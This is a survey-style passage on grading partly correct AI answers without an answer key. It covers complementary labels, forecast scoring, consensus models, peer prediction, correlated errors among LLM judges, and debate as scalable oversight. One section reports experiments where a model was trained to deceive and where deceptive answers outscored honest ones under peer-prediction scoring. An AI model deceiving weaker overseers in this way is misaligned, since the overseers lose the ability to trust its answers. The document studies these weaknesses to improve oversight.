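| Answer | Flat surface | Vertical drop | Value at 10° (correct value 0.174g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| g cos θ | Fails | Fails | 0.985g |
| g tan θ | Passes | Fails | 0.176g |
| g × θ/90° | Passes | Passes | 0.111g |

The checks correctly rank g cos θ last. But g × θ/90° passes every check and g tan θ does not, even though g tan θ is far more accurate on gentle slopes. An answer that passes more checks is not always closer to the truth, because a failed check may concern a case that hardly matters.

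An answer that fails a necessary condition is wrong, but one that passes is only more likely to be right. Proof B of the Erdős–Straus conjecture, for example, depends on an unproved lemma. Suppose the examiner has a credence of 0.2 in the lemma and searches many cases for a counterexample. If a false lemma would survive the search 30% of the time, finding no counterexample raises the credence to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 0.45. With the marks used earlier, B ranks above Proof A once the credence exceeds one third, so this result moves B above A, though the lemma may still be false.

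Scientists use such checks all the time, but a rubric made up only of them is largely untested for ranking wrong answers. In Jhen-Ke Lin's experiment, graders never received the criteria without the official answer. Ma and colleagues gave some graders only a marking scheme, but the problems came from competitions and had known solutions.

Zhao and colleagues come closer, because their system checks unfinished proofs of research problems. An ordinary program in the system works out which claims depend on which others, then calculates what share of the claims that depend on no other claim in the document have their own proofs. This can show that Proof B has a gap, but not whether the arguments it contains are valid.

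They also had three AI judges mark proofs from 0 to 10 without a reference solution. The scale describes what each range of marks means:

| Mark | What the proof achieves |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | The main argument is invalid or does not address the problem |
| 3–4 | The strategy is reasonable, but at least one crucial lemma or case is unproved |
| 5–6 | Most of the argument is established, and the remaining gaps are local |
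| 7–8 | The proof is complete and essentially correct, with minor faults |
| 9–10 | The proof is complete and fully correct |

Proof C, which checks a million cases and assumes the rest, would probably get 0–2. A and B would both get 3–4, since A is missing a crucial case and B is missing a crucial lemma. A judge who considered B's missing lemma a local gap might give it 5 or 6. The instructions also allow credit for a complete proof of a weaker result, based on how much of the original problem it settles. The judge would still have to decide whether A has settled three quarters of the conjecture or only the easy part.

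The judges and the mathematicians both rated the full system above the weaker version. The judges' scores averaged 8.53 for the full system and 6.63 for the weaker one, and the mathematicians gave them 25 and 16 passes. This is encouraging, but it compares only two averages. Because the mathematicians marked the proofs only as pass or fail, their verdicts can't be used to check whether the judges ordered individual incomplete proofs correctly.

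Grading with any list of separate checks can also penalise one mistake several times. If a law student makes an early mistake and reasons correctly from it, every later conclusion may differ from the expected one. German examination law forbids examiners from penalising the same error twice, but Nagl found no study that tested whether automatic graders of legal answers handle such cases correctly.

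### Specialists who can only rule answers out

A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments, which it calls complementary labels.

The method uses multiple-choice questions with K options and a specialist for each option. For each question, the overseer picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the option in that specialist's field. A yes identifies the correct answer, while a no rules out one wrong option. Because the overseer chose at random, every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

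Let A be the model's accuracy. When the model is right, it never picks the excluded option. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has picked one of K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the excluded one is 1/(K − 1). The rate at which it picks the excluded option is therefore (1 − A)/(K − 1), which rearranges to:

**Accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × the rate at which the model picks the excluded option**

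If there are four options and the model picks the excluded one on 10% of questions, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. Yin and colleagues write this estimate in the equivalent form (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where K is the number of options and q is the rate at which the model avoids the excluded option (90% in this example).

An exclusion carries less information than a correct answer. With K options and an accuracy of A, the overseer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many exclusions as correct answers to get an equally precise estimate. That is about 3.9 times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

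Yin and colleagues tested the formula on small OpenAI models, using 300 exclusions per test (120 for GPQA) and three runs. Figures in the table are percentages, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Test | Accuracy from all known answers | Average estimate from exclusions | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 77.0 | 12.5 |
| MedQA | 92.7 | 92.7 | 1.5 |
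| GPQA | 59.5 | 59.2 | 3.8 |
| MATH | 44.2 | 48.4 | 10.8 |
| MATH, with step-by-step reasoning | 83.9 | 80.4 | 2.8 |

The averages are close to the accuracies they estimate, but single runs can be far off. The method did worse on a small set of Japanese financial reports, where the model had to choose among 16 industries. Exclusions gave an estimate of 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from a sample of correct answers. Combining exclusions with a few correct answers usually gave steadier estimates than either alone. An automatic search guided by exclusions also produced AI agents that beat hand-designed ones on three tests.

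The researchers simulated specialists by generating exclusions from the known answers, so the simulated specialists never made a mistake. If real specialists each failed to recognise one in ten cases from their own field, a model that is 70% accurate on four-option questions would appear to be about 64% accurate, assuming its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. If specialists could also choose what to exclude, they might rule out only obviously wrong options, which the model rarely picks, and its accuracy would look too high.

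The formula estimates the model's average accuracy but is much less informative about any one answer. If the model is 70% accurate on four-option questions and its answer is not the excluded option, the chance that the answer is right rises only to 0.7/0.9, or 78%. An exclusion also doesn't show which of two wrong options is closer to the truth.

An overseer could apply the method separately to each part of an answer. For an outbreak of illness, one group of specialists could rule out types of contaminant and another could rule out ways the contaminant entered the water. Multiplying the estimated accuracy on each part by the points for that part, then adding the results, would give the model's estimated average partial credit. Yin and colleagues did not try this, and it would work only for questions that divide into parts that each have a complete list of options.

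### Waiting for the outcome

Some questions have no answer key today but will have one later. A forecast of next month's flu cases is an example. If the possible outcomes have a natural order, an overseer can grade forecasts with the ranked probability score, which gives credit for near misses. With K ordered categories, the score is:

**Ranked probability score = the sum, for k from 1 to K − 1, of (F_k − O_k)²**

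F_k is the forecast probability that the outcome falls in category k or lower, and O_k is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a hospital may have no flu cases, few, many or very many, and it turns out to have very many:

| Forecast | None | Few | Many | Very many | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "many" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Mostly "none" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.77 |
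| Certain of "many" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| No opinion | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The top two forecasts both gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.2, so a score based only on that number would be the same for both. The ranked probability score is better for the one that predicted many cases, because it was nearly right.

Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes with probability p that the outcome will be in category k or lower, but reports a probability of F_k, the expected penalty for that term is (F_k − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when F_k equals p.

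When a forecast is certain of one category, its score is the number of categories by which it misses, so the score measures closeness to the truth. But the forecast that was certain of "many" scored worse than the one with no opinion. An overseer who asks for a single definite answer and scores it this way may therefore rank "I don't know" above a near miss. The choice of categories also affects the score, because splitting a category in two adds a term to the sum.

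One outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 50%. The better forecaster gets the worse score the 30% of the time that the event doesn't happen. An overseer needs many outcomes to tell the two apart, and questions that resolve quickly may not resemble the ones that take decades.

Weather forecasters have long used the ranked probability score, but using it to replace an answer key for partly correct AI answers is still largely an idea. Another model could predict the score an answer will eventually get, and the overseer could use that prediction as a provisional grade while waiting for the outcome, though this too is largely an idea. The overseer could check the predictions as outcomes arrived and stop relying on a model that predicted badly. This would not help when the outcome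 never arrives, as with an illness whose cause nobody confirms or a conjecture nobody settles.

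## Scoring answers by agreement when there is no key

When no outcome will ever settle a question, an overseer can still put it to several people or models and compare their answers. Anthropologists faced this problem when they interviewed people about an unfamiliar culture. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed a model that uses only the answers to estimate both how much each person knows and what the correct answers are. *Test Theory Without an Answer Key* (Batchelder and Romney, 1988) developed the mathematics for yes-or-no questions.

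### How agreement reveals competence

People who know the answers agree with each other more often than people who are guessing. Suppose a respondent knows the answer to a share D of yes-or-no questions, called the respondent's competence, and guesses the rest, with yes and no equally likely. The respondent is right with probability D + (1 − D)/2 = (1 + D)/2.

On a yes-or-no question, two respondents match if both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of a match is:

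**Match rate = [(1 + D₁)(1 + D₂) + (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂)]/4 = (1 + D₁ × D₂)/2**

The match rate for one pair of respondents gives only the product of their competences, which is twice the match rate minus 1. Three respondents form three pairs, which is enough to find all three competences.

D₁, D₂ and D₃ can be calculated without an answer key. Suppose respondents 1 and 2 match on 71% of questions, 1 and 3 on 74%, and 2 and 3 on 78%. The products D₁D₂, D₁D₃ and D₂D₃ are then 0.42, 0.48 and 0.56. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives D₁² = 0.36, so D₁ is 0.6. D₂ is then 0.42/0.6 = 0.7, and D₃ is 0.48/0.6 = 0.8.

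The competences then help to estimate the key. Each respondent's vote gets a weight of ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)], the logarithm of the odds that the respondent is right, and the answer with more total weight wins. This can overrule a majority. For example, one respondent with a competence of 0.9 (weight 2.94) outvotes two with competences of 0.4 (weight 0.85 each).

Batchelder and Romney simulated ten respondents answering 50 questions. On average, the estimated competences were within 0.02 of the true ones, and they varied only slightly more than estimates made with the key. The method also worked well on a real true-or-false test that 41 students had taken, for which the researchers had the key. If the assumptions hold, an overseer needs only about 17 respondents with a competence of 0.5, or 4 with 0.9, to settle 95% of the questions with 95% confidence.

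### When everyone has copied the same mistake

The calculation depends on the respondents making their mistakes independently. Suppose three respondents have all copied from one source, with occasional slips, and each pair matches 90% of the time. The product of each pair's competences is then 0.8, so each respondent gets a competence of about 0.89. The calculation gives the same result whether the source is excellent or wrong about everything, because it measures only how faithfully the respondents copied it.

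Even when respondents' mistakes are independent, the match rates fit the estimated key and its exact opposite equally well. If every competence changes sign, so that people who were usually right are now usually wrong, the product of any two competences stays the same. Batchelder and Romney suggest choosing the key under which most respondents do better than chance, which is reasonable for most subjects but not for questions with popular wrong answers.

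Differences in difficulty between questions can also make the method overestimate competence. Suppose everyone knows the answers to half the questions and guesses the other half. Each respondent's true competence is 0.5. Two respondents will match on all the easy questions and about half the hard ones, or 75% overall, which gives an estimated competence of 0.71. Batchelder and Romney proposed a version with a separate difficulty for each question, but it has many more quantities to estimate.

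### Answers that are neither right nor wrong

Yes-or-no questions leave no room for partial credit. Batchelder and Romney recognised this limit and wrote that little progress is possible on graded scores until someone specifies a rule for turning answers into scores.

Dawid and Skene's more general method, published in 1979, handles any fixed set of categories. It estimates a table of error rates for each observer, showing how often that observer chooses each category when another is correct. It starts with a rough guess at the true categories, such as the majority verdicts, and uses that guess to estimate the error tables. It then uses the tables to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

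With such a table, an overseer can interpret a verdict of "partly correct". Suppose a grader gives this verdict to 50% of wrong answers, 60% of partly correct ones and 10% of correct ones. If the three categories are equally common, an answer that this grader calls partly correct has a 50% chance of being partly correct and a 42% chance of being wrong. The method can correct for a grader's individual habits, but habits that graders share can still distort its results.

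*Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) models each answer on a continuous scale as a consensus value plus a random error, adjusted for the respondent's tendency to answer too high or too low, or to use too much or too little of the scale. If the respondents share one consensus, the correlation between two people's answers equals the product of each person's correlation with that consensus. If the correlations between three people's answers were 0.42, 0.48 and 0.56, their correlations with the consensus would therefore be 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, as in the yes-or-no example.

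An overseer can then grade an answer by its distance from the estimated consensus. Suppose three respondents estimate the number of people who fell ill in a town as 100, 130 and 140, with typical errors of 10, 20 and 20. Weighting each estimate by the inverse square of its typical error gives a consensus of about 112, compared with a simple average of 123. A new answer of 110 is closer to the weighted consensus than an answer of 125 is, though the simple average would rank them the other way. (For marks on an ordered scale, Anders and Batchelder (2015), in *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case*, provide a similar model.)

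The continuous model can also detect groups with different standards. In a simulation with three groups of 20 people answering 30 questions, it put every person in the right group. If half the graders of an outbreak report weighted the facts as a doctor would and the other half as an engineer would, such a model might find a separate consensus for each half, while an average would hide the disagreement.

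But the model has to assume that the graders' average bias is zero, because it can't distinguish a uniformly generous panel from better answers. The automatic graders that Ma and colleagues tested all marked proofs too generously when they had no reference, so a consensus of their marks would also be too high. Anders and colleagues say that they are looking for a group's cultural truth, whereas forecasting models are meant to estimate the truth about the world. An overseer who uses the consensus as a key treats the two as the same.

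### Paying people to be honest

So far the respondents have had no reason to lie. If their pay or training depends on agreement, they may say whatever they expect others to say. When people are paid simply for matching, everyone does best by giving the same uninformative answer, according to *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023). Economists and computer scientists have designed payment schemes that avoid this.

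**Peer prediction**, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays respondents for how well their reports predict someone else's. Suppose a proof is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and each of two readers independently gets the right impression 80% of the time. If the first reader thinks the proof is flawed, the second has a 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 chance of thinking so too. The first reader's payment is the logarithm of the probability that their report implies for the second reader's report, minus the logarithm of 0.5, the probability of the second reader's report before the first is known.

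If the second reader is honest, reporting "flawed" earns the first reader an average of 0.07. Reporting "sound" implies a probability of only 0.32 that the second reader will say "flawed", and loses the first reader an average of 0.21. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. But if both readers always reported the opposite of what they thought, they would earn the same 0.07. The payment also depends on everyone sharing the same correct probabilities for how one reader's impression relates to another's.

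**The Bayesian truth serum**, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, works without the payer knowing those probabilities. Respondents choose an answer and predict what share of people will choose each one. They earn the logarithm of the ratio between their answer's actual share and the geometric mean of its predicted shares, plus a second payment for accurate predictions. Suppose 40% of people say that the Dutch government sits in The Hague and 60% say Amsterdam, but the predictions were 20% and 80%. The Hague earns ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69, while Amsterdam earns ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29. The Hague earns more, despite being less popular, because more people chose it than respondents predicted.

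Honest answers score higher because people who hold an opinion treat it as some evidence that others hold it too, so they expect it to be more common than people with other opinions predict. The argument assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and would update them in the same way. It also assumes that when an answer is more common than predicted, the reason is knowledge. A false rumour that 30% of people believe, but that people expect only 10% to believe, would also score highly.

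**Reciprocal scoring**, proposed by Ezra Karger and colleagues in 2021, is for forecasts that nobody can check soon. It rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. If the other group is trying to be accurate and has the same evidence, a forecaster's best prediction of its answer is usually their own honest estimate. But a forecaster who thinks the probability is 70% and expects the others to say 40% will score higher by saying 40%. Forecasters could also score well by agreeing in advance to all say 50%.

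These payments encourage people to report what they believe, but don't directly make those beliefs true. An honest group with a shared misconception will be paid for reporting it.

### Trials on language models

Goel adapted the idea of surprisingly common answers to a single language model. The method scores an answer by dividing its probability after the question by its probability after only a question mark. "Amsterdam" is a likely answer to many questions about Dutch cities, so it needs a higher probability after the question than "The Hague" does to get the same score.

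On *TruthfulQA*, the test of popular falsehoods, choosing the answer with the highest ratio instead of the most probable one raised the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2 7B from 34% to 58%. Much of that gain may have come from removing a bias against long answers, since just adjusting the probability for length gave 54%. For OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, though, adjusting for length did not improve on the original 36%, while the ratio gave 52%.

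The method also made LLaMA-2 7B much less accurate on some subjects. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 8% on questions about misinformation and from 86% to 29% on logical falsehoods. In many of the categories where accuracy fell, the benchmark's correct answer was "I have no comment", which is about equally likely after any question. These models are now very old, and the test counted answers only as right or wrong.

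*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to answers of several hundred words. A small language model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another model's answer. That other model's score is the increase in the logarithm of the probability, so the expert never has to decide whether either answer is right.

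They compared this with asking the same small model to grade answers directly. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with whether an answer was correct.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
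| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than direct grading when the expert was one of the three smallest models, and worse when it was one of the three largest. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so a helpful or misleading answer from another model changes its predictions more. If this pattern holds for stronger models, peer prediction would suit overseers who know much less than the systems they grade. But with the largest expert, peer prediction tended to score correct answers lower than wrong ones.

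The researchers note that even a good score tends to correlate weakly with a right-or-wrong label. When they averaged scores and accuracy by subject, the correlation was 0.50. It was 0.80 in mathematics and −0.56 in general knowledge, so the method needs checking in each subject. They suggest choosing an expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, which again raises the problem of whether the results carry over to questions without known answers.

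They also tested whether the scores favoured honest answers over deliberately deceptive ones from the same model. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest answer higher on 80% of questions when the answers came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. But when Qwen2.5-3B was the expert for answers from the larger Qwen2.5-7B, it scored the honest answer higher on only 44%. In another test, with a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deception scored higher than honesty once two of the four were deceptive. The scores were more resistant to deception when the expert was much smaller.

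Peer prediction also worked as a training signal in one experiment. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy with an expert of only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on direct grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

### How often models make the same mistakes

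All these methods work better when respondents' errors are independent, and current language models' errors often are not. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models that choose the better of two answers. They estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula:

**Effective number of judges = n/[1 + (n − 1) × ρ]**

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two sets of instructions each. Its ρ was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

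The strongest models shared more of their errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies made little difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong.

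Correlation this high would seriously distort the competence estimates. Suppose three graders each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a competence of 0.6. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, each pair will agree on about 86% of questions, compared with 68% if their errors were independent. The formula would then give each grader a competence of about 0.85 and an accuracy of 92%. The overseer would think the graders make fewer than half as many mistakes as they do.

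Other studies have found similar patterns on different tasks:

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | Nine judges labelling the same items | Worth 2.2 independent votes; all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | 15 models on multiple-choice law questions | Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average |
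| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts | Average error correlation of 0.77 |
| *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) | Repeated answers from one model | Median error correlation of 1.00 |

The forecasting figure partly reflects unpredictable events, because forecasters who all sensibly say 70% are wrong in the same direction when the event doesn't happen. Even so, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The last result means that asking one model the same question many times gives almost no independent evidence.

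Marks on a scale have the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with specialised decision models that grade against a rubric. One decision model's errors correlated with those of the language models on six of seven sets of ordered marks. Some of this correlation may come from unclear rubrics or disagreement among the human markers rather than shared mistakes about the facts.

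Adding small models to a panel of leading ones makes the panel's errors less correlated, but doesn't always make its majority more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone, because the small models were much less accurate. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

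Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure the errors that models share before relying on their vote. An overseer who doesn't know the answer to any of the questions has to take these labels from easier questions, where the models' shared mistakes may be different.

### Closeness or popularity

If scoring by agreement rewards popular answers, it ranks wrong answers by closeness to the truth only when closer answers are also more popular. This can happen. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy, and many people each have an independent 70% chance of being right about each condition. About 34% will give the true answer, 15% will say "cold, rainy and windy", 6% "cold, dry and windy" and 3% "cold, dry and still". Ranking these answers by popularity also ranks them by closeness to the truth.

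Suppose half of those people read a forecast of cold, dry and still weather and repeat it. That answer is wrong about everything, but it now has 51% support and the true answer has 17%, so a consensus score would rank the worst answer first. If the overseer then graded the other answers by their distance from it, "cold, dry and windy" would rank above "cold, rainy and windy", reversing their true order.

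Language models can converge strongly on the same wrong answer in multiple-choice tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular option would have received about 23% of the choices. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong option. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model scored 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote weighted by estimated competence might do better than a plain majority, but models that shared a mistake would look more competent than they were.

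These tests don't record how close each wrong option is to the truth, so they can't show whether the popular wrong options were also the closest to correct. Models may choose a wrong option because it is almost right, or because a common reasoning error leads to it.

When answers are partly correct, the result also depends on whether the overseer compares whole answers or individual judgments. Suppose seven respondents each make the same five yes-or-no judgments. Five make one mistake, each on a different judgment, and the other two copy a source that is wrong about all five. If the overseer looks for identical answers, the copied answer wins with two votes, because no other answer appears twice. If the overseer counts votes on each judgment separately, the correct side wins four to three every time. The five respondents with one mistake then score four out of five, and the two copiers score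 zero.

Counting agreement on each claim separately therefore makes it possible to identify nearly correct answers that have different flaws. This method would fail if one more respondent copied the bad source, because the wrong side would then have four of the eight votes on every judgment. It is also hard to apply to arguments whose parts depend on each other. If several examiners accept the unproved lemma in Proof B of the Erdős–Straus conjecture because they have all read the same papers, dividing the proof into steps won't make their judgments of the lemma independent.

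## Critics and debate as help for the grader

A critic is a person or AI system that looks for errors in an answer and explains them to the grader. One critic with a good counterexample can reveal a mistake that several respondents have copied, which a vote can't do. In a debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, who usually knows less than either of them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer unopposed.

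### Narrowing the question

A grader who only has to rank two answers can ignore everything the answers agree on, and debaters can find where the answers differ. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes debate as a way of repeatedly reducing a hard question to disagreements that a limited judge can settle.

Suppose two systems do a calculation with 1,024 steps, starting from the same numbers, and reach different results. The judge asks both for their value after step 512. If the values differ, the systems first diverged in the first half. If the values match, they diverged in the second half. After ten rounds of halving, the judge has a single step for which the two systems agree on the input and disagree on the output. The judge checks only that step. If one of the systems made no mistakes, this is enough to identify it.

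Debate works only if the judge can settle the final disagreement. A critic of Proof B, the attempted proof of the Erdős–Straus conjecture with one unproved lemma, could point to the lemma. The judge would then know where the gap is but not whether the lemma is true.

Early experiments on debate gave encouraging results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), non-expert human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% without help. For language model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. But the debaters could read a passage that the judges could not, so some of the benefit may have come from the judges learning what the relevant parts of the text said.

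*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the comparison between debate and consultancy to mathematics, coding and logic, and found that debate did better on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly chosen answer. But this setup understates how well consultancy can work, because the consultant has to argue for a wrong answer about half the time.

### A critic for a weaker judge

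A fairer test lets the consultant defend its own answer and shows the judge everything the debaters can see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) ran this test on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. One model, the proposer, solves the problem and argues for its solution. In the debates, a critic also says whether it agrees with the solution and why. A weaker model then judges the solution correct or incorrect, with no partial credit.

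The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which penalises a judge for giving the same verdict too often. They calculated an F1 score for each of the two verdicts:

**F1 = 2 × P × R/(P + R)**

Precision (P) is the share of times the judge is right when it gives a particular verdict, and recall (R) is the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

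The table shows how often each judge could solve the problems alone and how many points higher its macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Judge's own solve rate | Gain from debate | Checking, consultancy | Checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
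| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges and made no statistically significant difference to the other two. For the three it helped, the rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while the rate of rejecting correct ones stayed about the same.

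Elasky and colleagues also compared the critics with judges who saw only the problem and the proposed solution. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than these judges at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Judges with a critic came within 3 points of the critic's own score, which suggests that debate also beat judging without a critic. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

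In the successful pairings, the judge's verdict after seeing only the solution and the critic's first statement matched its verdict after a full debate 94–99% of the time. An overseer could therefore get most of the benefit of debate from a single critique.

Five pairings are too few to establish when debate works. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the first pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. *When does debate help a weak judge?* also describes the successful judges as those above a certain level of capability. That explanation is hard to separate from the critic's advantage. The judge's ability to solve the problems doesn't explain the results, though, because Gemini 3 Flash benefited and gpt-oss-20B did not.

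### When both answers are wrong

A debate between a right answer and a wrong one leaves out the case that matters most for partial credit, where both answers are wrong. If two systems make independent mistakes, both are wrong on 4% of questions when each answers 80% correctly, and on 64% when each answers only 20% correctly. On very hard questions, the judge may usually see two wrong answers.

Judges seem to do badly when both systems in a debate are wrong. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported on debates in which both systems chose their own positions. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and showing the judge only the answers worked at least as well as either. When both systems were wrong, judges tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible, and reading the debate made this worse.

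One approach is to judge each answer separately. Under the judge's instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the critic wins whenever the answer is incorrect, so it doesn't need a better answer of its own. Given two answers, the judge can reject both but can't rank them.

Winning an argument about one error does not show which answer has fewer errors overall. Suppose two systems summarise a clinical trial of a drug to prevent strokes:

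| Claim | Summary X | Summary Y |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | Right | Wrong |
| Dose | Wrong | Right |
| Length of treatment | Wrong | Right |
| Main side effect | Wrong | Right |
| Effect on strokes | Wrong | Wrong |

The debater for X points out that Y gives the wrong number of patients. The judge checks a public register and finds that X has the right number. If the debate ends there, X wins, even though it has four errors and Y has two.

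The debaters could instead list every error they can find in each other's summaries, and the judge could rule on each one. Y would then win three points to one. But a simple tally treats all errors as equally serious. If the number of patients were worth four points and each other claim one, X would win four to three. The overseer would have to set these weights before the debate, because each debater has a reason to exaggerate the importance of the other's mistakes.

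Neither debater gains by mentioning the effect on strokes, since both summaries make the same mistake about it. This doesn't affect the ranking, but a judge who scored each summary would be too generous to both. A separate critic with no summary to defend could point out the shared error, unless it made the same mistake.

The judge also needs to be able to say "neither is correct" and, separately, "neither is closer." Without the first verdict, "Y wins" could mean either that Y is right or that it is less wrong than X, and the overseer might treat Y as true in both cases. The second would allow for a tie.

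A tally of the errors critics find would depend on how thoroughly they search. Suppose answer X has four errors and answer Y has two. If one critic finds 40% of the errors in X and another finds 90% of those in Y, they will find an average of 1.6 errors in X and 1.8 in Y, and X will wrongly look better. Using the same critic for both would help, unless it finds mistakes more easily in one style of writing than another.

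Counting the flaws that critics find is not enough to grade proofs. If critics fairly pointed out one gap in Proof A and one in Proof B, the judge would still have to weigh B's lemma against A's easier cases. The critics could help by looking for a counterexample to the lemma or by showing that it is as hard to prove as the whole conjecture.

Debate that awards partial credit remains mostly a proposal, and few experiments have tested anything like it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that research on debate and similar methods has concentrated on whether judges reach the right yes-or-no verdict. Elasky and colleagues leave grading with rubrics to future work.

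### Finding the real flaw

If a judge rejects a wrong answer for a mistaken reason, the yes-or-no verdict is still right, but any partial credit probably won't be. For example, a judge who rejects Proof B because of an imagined mistake in its first line may give it almost no credit, even though its only real gap is near the end.

Recchia and colleagues collected solutions in which experts had marked the errors, and tested how well eight models from 2024 and 2025 could classify solutions as correct or flawed and identify the errors in the flawed ones. The table gives the best model's score on each task. The first column is an F1 score and the second is the share of flawed solutions in which the model identified the same error as the expert, so the two aren't directly comparable.

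| Material | Correct or flawed (F1) | Same error as the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% |
| University mathematics | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | Not measured | 40% |

Some models were much better at recognising flawed solutions than at saying what the flaw was. On the science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but was worse at identifying the flaws.

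The last row is the most relevant to debate. Each argument had the correct verdict on whether a program worked but did not correctly identify its errors, much as a critic might reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. The best model identified the problem with the argument only 40% of the time, and the human baseline was 26%. The human experts often disagreed, so some of these cases may have no clear answer.

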